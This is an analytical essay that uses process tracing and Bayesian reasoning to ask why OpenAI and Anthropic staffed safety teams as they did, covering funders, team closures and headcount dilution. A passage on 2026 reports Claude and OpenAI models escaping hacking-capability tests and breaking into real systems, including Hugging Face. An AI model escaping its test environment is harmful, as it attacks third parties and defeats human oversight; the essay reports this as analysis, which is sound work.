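| September and October 2024 | Investors provide $6.6 billion | OpenAI creates the Mission Alignment team |
| February 2026 | No change | OpenAI disbands the Mission Alignment team |

Some of the funding dates are quite firm. Tech Emails dates Altman's request that Musk give $20 million a year to 25 February 2016, and The Verge reports that Musk agreed to do so for three years. Musk's adviser later confirmed gifts of $15.4 million in 2016 and $16 million in 2017. Delouya and colleagues put his total at $38 million, so he had given more than four fifths of it by the time he left the board, and in his last years as a donor he mainly paid OpenAI's rent.

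The staffing column is much weaker because no document gives the size of the safety team. Even OpenAI's total staff is uncertain. Its 2017 tax return lists 99 employees, but Sutskever counted 55 in July of that year. The figure on the tax form is meant to cover everyone employed at any time during the year, which would include interns and people who had left. If five people worked on safety, they would be 9% of staff by Sutskever's count and 5% by the tax return. In March 2019, OpenAI (2019) said it had around 100 employees working on capabilities, safety and policy, but did not say how many worked on each.

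It is also unclear whose beliefs to test before 2019. Altman and Musk were co-chairs, while Brockman and Sutskever ran the lab day to day. Altman became chief executive only when OpenAI formed the new company.

### Concern before money

The leaders' stated concern appeared before worried donors did. If it had appeared only afterward, funder selection would be the better explanation. Musk's warning dates from 2014. In February 2015, Altman published a blog post calling superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, three months before he wrote to Musk about the project.

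Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was the first large donor to OpenAI, apart from Musk, known for funding work on extinction risk. It made its grant in March 2017. OpenAI's tax return for 2016 lists building a safety team among that year's accomplishments, so the grant cannot have caused the creation of the first team.

Open Philanthropy said the case for its grant depended less on the money than on the chance to help shape OpenAI's approach to safety and governance, and its director, Holden Karnofsky, joined the board. It also disclosed that Amodei and another OpenAI safety researcher, Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. When Altman was planning the lab in June 2015, he proposed Moskovitz as one of five people to govern it. These connections make a common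 origin more plausible, because the donor and some of the safety researchers belonged to the same circle.

Musk is the bigger difficulty because he was both a leader and the main funder. His fear of AI was therefore both the leader's and the funder's, and no sequence of dates can separate the two. We can still ask whether he used his money to demand safety staff. The condition he raised in October 2015 was about governance, because he did not want to fund something that went in the wrong direction.

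Musk did not always get on with the safety staff either. According to Mint's *The messy courtroom drama over AI’s biggest breakup*, he called an intern, Joshua Achiam, a "jackass" for challenging him over AI safety at a company meeting. Amodei, then a safety team lead, helped award Achiam a trophy of a golden donkey's backside. This single exchange counts slightly against the idea that Musk was the team's patron, though it does not show that he opposed safety work.

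To put a number on this, suppose funder selection comes in two equally likely versions. In one, Musk imposed the safety team, and in the other a later donor did. Concern and a safety team before Open Philanthropy's grant have a probability of 0.9 under belief-driven allocation, 0.9 if Musk imposed the team and 0.1 if a later donor did:

Likelihood ratio = 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8

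The probability of belief-driven allocation rises from 50% to 64%. For a researcher who thought from the outset that Musk was four times as likely as a later donor to have imposed the team, the likelihood ratio would be only 1.2, and the probability would rise to 55%.

The dates count more heavily against reverse causation. Both co-chairs gave warnings before OpenAI had any staff, so its safety staff cannot have inspired them. The safety staff may have influenced later decisions. In January 2018, Altman told Musk that some of the safety team had many concerns about a plan to raise money by selling digital tokens, and two months later the plan had been abandoned. But Musk had refused to support it in the meantime, saying it would destroy OpenAI's credibility, so the safety team may not have made the difference. If early warnings from both co-chairs have a probability of 0.9 under belief-driven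 allocation and 0.1 under reverse causation, the probability of belief-driven allocation relative to reverse causation rises from 50% to 90%, at least for the original team.

### Changes of funder, staff and tone

Safety work at OpenAI survived Musk's withdrawal. The Charter came out after he had left the board, and a year later safety was still one of the lab's three main areas. If funder selection explained safety staffing, we would have expected the team to shrink. But Open Philanthropy was by then paying about $10 million a year and Karnofsky was on the board, so one funder worried about safety had partly replaced another.

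Microsoft provides a cleaner comparison. Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* quotes Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, as "highly skeptical of an imminent breakthrough in AGI", and reports that the company was partly driven by fear of losing out to Amazon's cloud business. An investor with those views had little reason to demand research on extinction. Yet about six months after Microsoft said it would invest several billion dollars more, OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, which was supposed to find ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. The new money may have made the team affordable, but Microsoft probably did not tell OpenAI to create it.

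OpenAI attributes its changing finances to AI research becoming far more expensive than its founders expected. OpenAI admitted in a draft of its 2019 announcement, which Altman sent to Musk, that it had been unable to raise enough as a non-profit and had feared that becoming an ordinary company would mean giving up its mission. In the published version, it said only that no existing legal structure struck the right balance. Musk's lawyer argued in his closing speech that OpenAI's leaders had enriched themselves and failed to prioritise safety, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. The verdict does not settle that argument, because the jury did not have to decide how much safety work OpenAI should have done.

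Staff departures are harder to interpret. When Amodei's group left, OpenAI lost many of its most prominent safety researchers although its chief executive had not changed, as the staff-selection explanation predicts. OpenAI then hired Jan Leike from DeepMind in early 2021 to lead alignment research, and two years later it created a larger team for that work. A leader who wanted safety work would have refilled the posts, but a lab with many eager applicants would have done the same. Open Philanthropy's grant also ended at about the time of the departures, so a researcher cannot tell whether losing the people or losing the funder mattered more in the short run.

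Altman's public statements match safety staffing in one case. He signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction at the end of May 2023, and OpenAI announced Superalignment five weeks later. Sutskever and Leike, who led the team, were senior advocates for it and may have persuaded Altman to support it. That would be reverse causation, and it would have happened seven years after OpenAI formed its first safety team.

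OpenAI's staffing changed before its public statements did. It dissolved the Superalignment team in May 2024. In 2025, Altman said that living through the changes AI brings would feel "impressive but manageable", and in 2026 OpenAI dropped its Charter's promise to help a competitor. If a change in Altman's outlook caused the cuts, he did not express it publicly for about a year.

This history weakens funder selection most. If the events after Musk's exit and Microsoft's arrival have a probability of 0.6 under belief-driven allocation and 0.3 under funder selection, the probability that belief-driven allocation is the right explanation of the two rises from 50% to 67%. The history barely changes the odds between belief-driven allocation and staff selection, because OpenAI rebuilt its safety work after the first wave of departures but closed a team after the second.

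### A failed change of leader

OpenAI nearly gave researchers the comparison they lack when its board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes the board's statement that he "was not consistently candid" with it. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took over for a weekend, followed by Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming company Twitch. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days.

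Five days is too short to measure a leader's effect on staffing. Even if Shear had stayed, the comparison would have been poor, because he had publicly supported slowing AI development, so one leader who professed concern would have replaced another. The threatened departures would also have distorted the share of employees working on safety. Suppose 50 of the 770 employees worked on safety, and 20 of them were among the 70 who would have remained. The safety share would have risen from 6% to 29% even if Shear had hired nobody.

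Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Sutskever, three of the four directors who had removed Altman, lost their board seats after the crisis. Altman was therefore less constrained in 2024 than in 2023. This matters because the Superalignment team later ended under the same chief executive but a different board.

### The end of Superalignment

Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI closed their team less than a year after creating it. Leike wrote that safety had taken a back seat to products and that his team had struggled to get computing power. The journalist Jeremy Kahn, citing unnamed sources, reported that the team never received the 20% of computing power OpenAI had promised. That promise covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, spread over four years, so if OpenAI's total had grown fivefold in that time, the team's share would have been 4%.

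OpenAI says it spread the team's work across its research groups and appointed another co-founder, John Schulman, to lead alignment research. Altman publicly agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do. OpenAI did something similar with its Mission Alignment team, which it created in 2024 under Achiam, the former intern. In 2026 it moved the team's members to other teams and made Achiam chief futurist. Closing a team does not necessarily reduce the safety share. OpenAI listed eight safety subteams and projects for the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey, so a good deal of safety work continued.

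Suppose, however, that safety staffing did fall. Altman had said since 2015 that he feared catastrophe, and he was chief executive throughout. If the beliefs he professed determined staffing, the team should have lasted. His actual beliefs could still have determined staffing if he never sincerely feared catastrophe, or had privately stopped fearing it, but the evidence for that has to come from something other than the team's closure.

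Some evidence casts doubt on Altman's candor. In the September 2017 email in which they challenged Musk, Brockman and Sutskever also asked Altman whether AGI was truly his primary motivation and complained that his stated reasons for wanting to be chief executive had changed. Murati testified in 2026 that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. She said he was not telling the truth. Big Technology identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo, released in November 2023.

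All three had their own motives for complaining. Brockman and Sutskever were in the middle of a negotiation, and Murati now runs a competing company. Their complaints are also about candour, not fear of AI, and a person can mislead colleagues about a safety review and still believe that AI might kill everyone. If complaints like these are twice as likely when a leader's professed fear is insincere, they would raise a 50% probability of insincerity to 67%. That increase is too small to defend belief-driven allocation by itself.

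Staff selection fits the episode more easily, because the team closed after two leaders who cared about the work left. If a closure in these circumstances has a probability of 0.5 under staff selection and 0.2 under the hypothesis that Altman's constant, sincere fear determined staffing, the probability of the fear hypothesis falls from 50% to 29%. The loss of the safety-minded directors would explain the closure about as well as staff selection does. But if everyone on the team who stayed continued the same work elsewhere in the company, and OpenAI replaced those who left, staff selection and the fear hypothesis predict the closure about equally, and the probability stays near 50%. OpenAI's personnel records for the summer of 2024 would show whether this happened.

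## Process tracing applied to Anthropic

Dates helped distinguish between explanations at OpenAI because its funders and its safety staff changed years apart. Anthropic's founders, first investors and first employees all arrived within about five months, and many of them already knew one another, so several explanations of its safety team predict the same events in the same order. Anthropic also has no public record comparable to the OpenAI founding emails released through Musk's lawsuit, so most of the evidence comes from company announcements, a share prospectus and press reports.

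### The founders and their first investors

Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's vice-president of research, left at the end of 2020 after a dispute with its executives. His sister Daniela, who had been OpenAI's vice-president of safety and policy, became president of Anthropic. At least nine other OpenAI employees joined them, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million*.

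Anthropic (2021) announced in its first public statement, on 28 May 2021, that it had raised $124 million. Jaan Tallinn led the round, and the other named investors were Dustin Moskovitz, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, James McClave and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a non-profit funder. Moskovitz's grantmaker, Open Philanthropy, already had close ties to both Amodeis in 2017, four years before Anthropic was founded.

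Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led Anthropic's second funding round, of $580 million, in April 2022. His colleagues Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh also took part, and Tallinn, McClave and the Center for Emerging Risk Research invested again. Anthropic had around 40 people at the time.

The table lists staff numbers alongside later funding. Anthropic's announcements and prospectus confirm the first funding round, the investors in the second and the filing date. Most of the other funding dates come from Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street*, a history of the company's fundraising.

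| Date | Founders and staff | Money and control |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 and 2017 | Amodei co-writes two papers on AI safety | Anthropic does not exist yet |
| December 2020 | Amodei leaves OpenAI | No announced investors |
| May 2021 | At least 11 people from OpenAI | $124 million, led by Tallinn |
| April 2022 | About 40 staff | $580 million, led by Bankman-Fried |
| January 2023 | 85 staff | No new round |
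| May 2023 | No count published | $450 million, led by Spark Capital, with Google |
| September 2023 | No count published | Amazon commits up to $4 billion |
| Late 2023 | 300 staff | No new round |
| End of 2024 | About 940 staff | Amazon has committed another $4 billion |
| May 2026 | No count published | $65 billion, at a valuation of $965 billion |
| September 2026 | About 5,300 staff | Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public |
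| November 2026 | No count published | Shares start trading on Nasdaq |

### What the founders' earlier research rules out

Anthropic's first announcement lists research that its team had done before. The list includes *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that Amodei wrote with several colleagues about accidents in machine learning, such as a system that finds a loophole in the goal its designers gave it. It also includes a 2017 paper on training a system by asking people which of two behaviours they prefer. Amodei and Tom Brown, another of Anthropic's founders, were among the co-authors of that paper.

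These papers came out about five and four years before Anthropic's first funding round, so investors cannot have created the founders' interest in safety by offering to fund the company. The papers are weaker evidence that the founders feared catastrophe. A researcher might study loopholes in a system's goal because they could one day kill everyone, or because they are an interesting engineering problem.

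The order of events also doesn't show why the investors chose this company. Tallinn had financed research on extinction risk for years, and he might have picked the founders because of what they had published. Or the founders, the investors and the first recruits might all have become worried through the same books, friends and meetings before any of them thought of starting a lab.

Suppose a researcher starts with four explanations for the first safety team, treats them as mutually exclusive, and gives each a probability of 25%. The evidence is that the founders had published safety research years earlier.

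| Explanation | Probability of the evidence | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The founders' fear led them to hire safety staff | 0.9 | 30% |
| Investors imposed the safety team | 0.3 | 10% |
| Investors chose founders who already planned a safety team | 0.9 | 30% |
| Founders, investors and recruits shared an earlier influence | 0.9 | 30% |

The evidence makes it much less likely that investors imposed the team, but it does not change the relative odds of the other three explanations. Ten more early papers would not change those odds either, because all three explanations predict such papers equally well.

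Reverse causation, in which safety staff shape leaders' beliefs, is hard even to define for the period when Anthropic was founded. At OpenAI, a researcher could ask whether safety staff had influenced Altman. Anthropic's leaders were former researchers and safety managers, so the leaders and the people who might have persuaded them were largely the same.

The announcement of 28 May 2021 is compatible with two explanations of Tallinn's investment. He may have invested because the founders were worried, which would make his money a mediator, or a shared circle of friends may have produced both the worry and the money, which would make the circle a confounder.

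### Two accounts of why the founders left

Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that the founders wrote in a letter to prospective shareholders that they had started Anthropic largely to help the world gain AI's benefits and "avoid its dangers". They wrote this more than five years after founding the company, in a document meant to sell shares.

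The 2021 funding announcement is closer to the founding and has a different tone. Amodei said the goal was research that would make AI systems "more capable, general, and reliable". The company called itself an AI safety and research company and promised to work on systems that people could interpret and steer, but it did not mention extinction or catastrophe. The founders may have left out their fears because such fears would have sounded strange to ordinary engineers, whom the company was also trying to recruit. If so, the announcement understates their beliefs, as OpenAI's launch announcement did.

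A critic from the AI safety community argues in a forum post that the founders behaved in effect as "moderate accelerationists". Amodei co-led the OpenAI team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3, the predecessors of ChatGPT. In January 2020 he and three other future founders of Anthropic co-wrote a paper on scaling laws, which describe how a model improves with more data, computing power and parameters. The critic thinks publishing this work showed competitors how to advance faster, and that founding another lab added to the competition.

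The critic relies on the journalist Karen Hao's history of OpenAI. According to Hao, Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on all ten thousand chips that Microsoft was about to supply, although some colleagues preferred to scale up gradually. He argued that OpenAI should build larger models as fast as it could but delay releasing them, so that it had time to make them safe before a less careful competitor caught up. He had also told Hao that he wanted a language model good enough to hold a real conversation about human values, so that people could train it with their feedback.

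The critic admits that the post is not a balanced analysis. Its central claim is a counterfactual guess that a product like ChatGPT would have arrived years later without this group. But the critic also grants that Amodei's circle cared about existential safety. An opponent has little reason to concede that, so it is slightly better evidence of sincerity than the founders' own letter.

The two accounts therefore disagree more about what the founders' fear led them to do than about what they feared. If Amodei believed that a careful lab had to reach the frontier first, his fear would have given him reason to hire engineers and buy chips as well as hire safety researchers. A stronger fear could then lower the share of staff working on safety. Anthropic's list of its team's earlier work has this mixture, with GPT-3 and scaling laws alongside safety papers.

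### Weaknesses of funding dates and hiring timelines

A funding announcement gives the latest date by which an investor had become involved, but the investor may have had influence months earlier. Amodei left OpenAI in December 2020, and Anthropic announced its first funding round in May 2021. The announcement date does not show whether Tallinn promised money before the founders resigned, which may have helped cause their departure, or was first approached in March 2021, too late to have influenced it.

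Anthropic filed the paperwork for its share sale confidentially on 1 June 2026 and made it public on 26 October, 147 days later. During those months it was preparing for shareholders and had reason to consider how its staffing would look to them. A researcher who dated the influence of public investors from October would wrongly rule them out as a cause of anything Anthropic did that summer.

Founders can also respond to investors they have not met yet. A founder who knows that Tallinn pays for research on extinction risk may write a safety team into the business plan before their first meeting. Because the plan came before the contact, the staffing would look driven by the founder's beliefs, even though the hope of funding shaped it. Even a sincere founder might plan a safety team of 15 people instead of five with Tallinn in mind.

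Hiring timelines have a different weakness because researchers often reconstruct them from the online profiles of current employees, which omit everyone who has left. Suppose a lab hired 20 safety researchers and 20 engineers in its first year, and 12 of the safety researchers and four of the engineers later left. The profiles would show eight safety researchers and 16 engineers, making the safety share of first-year hires look like 33% instead of 50%. If the lab's safety share is 40% today, the profiles would suggest that it had risen when it had actually fallen.

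This problem may soon get worse at Anthropic, because its early employees can now afford to leave. At the end of June 2026, staff stock options were worth about $98 billion more than it would cost to exercise them, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. Current and former employees could also sell shares in a $4.66 billion offer that April. Limits on selling will expire during 2027. If a safety researcher disappears from the profiles that year, the departure date alone will not show whether they retired rich or resigned in protest.

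### Growth and dilution

A lab can enlarge its safety team and still lower its safety share. Suppose an invented lab has 30 safety staff out of 100 employees, and later has 150 out of 1,500. The team has grown fivefold while the share has fallen from 30% to 10%. If nobody left, the lab hired 1,400 people, of whom 120 work on safety:

Safety share of new hires = 120 / 1,400 = 8.6%

The safety share among new hires reflects recent decisions better than the overall share does, because the overall share still includes the first 100 people. But the share among new hires can also be misleading. If 700 of the new hires work in sales and customer support, and the original staff were all technical, the lab now has 800 technical employees. Safety staff are 19% of those, so about half of the apparent fall came from hiring sales and support staff.

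Anthropic has grown much faster than the invented lab. The Information reported that it went from 85 staff at the start of 2023 to 300 late that year, while OpenAI went from 375 in February to 770. If neither company had hired or lost any safety researchers in that time, the share of staff working on safety would have fallen by 72% at Anthropic and 51% at OpenAI. Anyone comparing the two trends would have concluded that Anthropic was losing interest in safety faster, even though its share fell faster only because it started with fewer staff.

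The prospectus adds headcount figures to the record. IBTimes UK gives about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on 30 September 2026. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that headcount grew by about 170% in the year to September 2026, which implies roughly 1,960 employees a year earlier. These totals give a better denominator for the safety share than anything available before, but the number of safety staff still has to come from elsewhere.

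The only recent outside count is Glass.ai's estimate of 119 safety staff in March 2026, which Anthropic disputes. Anthropic's total headcount that month must have been between about 1,960 and 5,300, so the estimate implies that 2% to 6% of staff worked on safety. If, for illustration, half of the 40 people at Anthropic in April 2022 worked on safety, the safety team would have grown about sixfold in four years while its share of staff fell from 50% to 6% or less. To keep the share at 50% in September 2026, Anthropic would have needed 2,650 safety staff.

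Belief-driven allocation does not clearly predict either the size of the safety team or its share of staff. A leader who thinks a certain set of research problems has to be solved may want 150 good researchers however many salespeople the company employs. The team's share would then fall as the company hired more salespeople, even if the leader was as worried as before. Another leader might think that every new product brings new dangers and try to keep the share constant. Anyone testing the explanation should decide which of these it predicts before looking at the figures. Otherwise, they could cite a growing team or a falling share to support whichever conclusion they preferred.

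Headcount is also becoming a worse measure of effort. Rai, in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, and that the company increasingly uses it to automate safety audits. Since April, Anthropic's own use of Claude, valued at the prices customers pay, has been worth more than its monthly payroll, excluding stock awards. A leader worried about safety could now do more by assigning computing power to it than by hiring, and headcount would not reflect that.

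### Changes of investor

The change in Anthropic's investors after 2022 should provide a test. If safety-minded investors had been sustaining the safety team, the team should have shrunk, or at least grown more slowly, once commercial investors supplied most of the money.

FTX collapsed in November 2022, and Anthropic's next funding round came from Spark Capital, Google and others. When Anthropic announced the round, it described its team as focused on alignment techniques and advertised a new feature that let customers submit hundreds of pages at once. Yasmin Razavi, a Spark partner who specialises in fast-growing software companies, joined the board. Amazon invested four months later. *Anthropic's IPO*, in Daily Sabah, reports that Amazon has now invested at least $13 billion and that Google has committed up to $40 billion, compared with $704 million in the first two rounds together.

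The test fails for lack of data. Nobody has published the size of the safety team in 2021, 2022 or 2023, and the two later outside counts, 40 in 2025 and 119 in 2026, used different definitions. Safety work continued under commercial investors, which counts against the strongest version of funder selection, in which the work would have stopped. But we do not know whether it grew more slowly than it would have with more money from people like Tallinn.

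Anthropic's voting rules give some indirect evidence. According to the prospectus, the strategic partners that invested in the company mostly hold non-voting shares. The seven co-founders control 50.1% of the votes on most matters through a single special share. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, elects a majority of the directors. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders will largely run the company as long as enough of them stay, and that they and the employees together can overrule the trust. Large investors would therefore find it hard to order a cut or an increase in the safety team.

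They could still change the safety share without mentioning safety. Daily Sabah reports that Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon and about $114.5 billion with Google on cloud computing over the next seven to ten years. To pay for that, it has to sell far more, which requires salespeople, support staff and product engineers, and hiring them lowers the safety share. This would be an effect of funding on staffing, but quite different from an investor demanding or forbidding safety research.

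### The transfer of 150 engineers

In 2026 Anthropic reassigned roughly 150 product engineers to safety-related work on security, reliability and privacy, according to Dey's *Anthropic resumes external cyber tests after Claude AI hacks* (31 August). Dey describes the move as one of the company's responses to a series of accidents in which Claude models, during tests of their hacking ability, reached the internet and broke into real computer systems. The obvious reading is that the accidents caused the transfer.

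The dates make that less certain. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into another company, Hugging Face. Anthropic says in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that this disclosure prompted it to review its own tests. A letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, dates the start of the review to 23 July and the earliest incident to April, so Anthropic did not notice that incident for about three months. Anthropic published its findings on 30 July. The UK AI Security Institute reported a further incident on 4 August, which Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

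But according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*, the 150 engineers moved only temporarily, during an earlier company-wide security push. If that push began before 21 July, the accidents cannot have caused it, because nobody at Anthropic knew about them yet. If it began in the last week of July, the accidents probably did cause it. A researcher who relied on the news report's date would have missed this difference.

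An earlier push could have had other causes. In April, Anthropic had restricted access to a model called Mythos Preview because it was so good at hacking, which gave the company more reason to guard the model from thieves. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, its public plan for improving safety, says that many of its goals will need large company-wide efforts. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares from at least the beginning of June, and better security would have reassured investors. Even the exact date of the transfer might not show which of these was the cause, though a memo announcing it could.

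The transfer involved more people than the 119 whom Glass.ai had counted as Anthropic's entire safety staff five months before. Counting them all as safety staff would have raised the total to 269 and the safety share from about 2% to 5% of a company of 5,300. Most of them probably should not count, because reliability work often means keeping a service running and privacy work protects customers' data. An engineer who spends two months protecting a model from theft and then returns to product work is a borderline case. A survey taken during the push might therefore have found a safety share twice as high as one taken a few months later.

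Neither the leader nor the control of the company had changed, so neither can explain by itself why staff moved in 2026 and not in 2025. Something else must have prompted the move, whether an accident, a more dangerous model or the approaching share sale. Belief could still have affected the size of the response. A chief executive who thought the accidents trivial might have moved only ten engineers. OpenAI and Meta had similar accidents that summer, and Dey describes OpenAI's response, which included slowing much of its model development, as broader than Anthropic's. The leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic both warn of catastrophe, so comparing their responses does little to measure the effect of belief. Meta's staffing decisions after its accident would be more useful.

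The transfer counts against staff selection as an explanation of this change. The engineers had joined Anthropic to build products, and no one has reported that they asked to move. Management decided what they would work on. Staff selection may explain why so many people in the safety team applied to Anthropic, but it explains little about why the company reassigned people it already employed.

### Staffing after the share sale

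Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, in the largest initial public offering on record. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the company raised $81.3 billion from the offering and another $26 billion from six technology companies, including Microsoft and Nvidia. The same day, Amodei said the company's talent would have to be directed "even more so than it has already" towards checking that its systems were safe, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

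He soon partly acted on this. Anthropic postponed initial training of its next generation of models from November to January and moved dozens of employees from model development to cybersecurity, monitoring and safeguards, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*. Amodei called the delay a precaution and said that no incident or well-founded concern had prompted it. Mowshowitz had read the October prospectus to mean that Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry did, so the delay was at least a mild surprise.

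If Amodei's account is accurate, this is the clearest case so far of a worried leader assigning staff to safety. He did so shortly after a large group of ordinary investors, most of whom presumably want growth, had bought in. Suppose such a move has a probability of 0.4 under belief-driven allocation and 0.2 under funder selection. The likelihood ratio is then 2, which raises the probability of belief-driven allocation from 50% to 67%.

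That number calls for caution because the account comes from the leader whose motives are in question, and a chief executive with new shareholders would rather announce a precaution than an accident. The decision may also predate the share sale. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reported in October that Anthropic had already delayed training a powerful model over security concerns, which may have been the same delay. A company with more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments can also afford a six-week delay fairly easily.

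Even a ratio of 2 applies only to the staff who moved in November 2026. It is not evidence about how the safety team began in 2021, when Amodei had neither the money nor the employees to make such a choice.

### Rivals that fit the same dates

Three explanations for the first safety team fit the known sequence of events about equally well. The founders may have hired safety staff because they feared AI, investors may have picked founders who were going to hire such staff anyway, or the founders' fear, the money and the recruits may all have come from one circle of people. A fourth explanation, that people joined because they already wanted to do safety research, is almost as hard to separate from these three. The first recruits followed the Amodeis out of OpenAI, and they may have wanted to do safety research, to work with people they trusted, or both. Prominent members of the safety community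 also encouraged engineers to apply.

The records most likely to separate these explanations are private ones from the months around the founding.

| Explanations to separate | Useful record | Finding that would favour the founders' fear |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' fear and investors' choice | Budgets and offers from before May 2021 | The founders turned down easier money to keep their safety plans |
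| Founders' fear and common origin | Letters from before December 2020 | The founders proposed the safety team before friends or donors discussed it |
| Founders' fear and staff selection | Early job plans and applications | The founders set the number of safety posts before they knew who would come |

Even with these records, belief-driven allocation would be hard to test at Anthropic because it is a claim about one leader, and Anthropic has seven co-founders, who decide by majority how to vote their special share. Several had worked on safety before 2021. If Dario Amodei alone had stopped fearing catastrophe, the other six might have insisted on the same safety team. Replacing all seven with unworried founders could have had a very large effect, but the result would hardly have been the same company.
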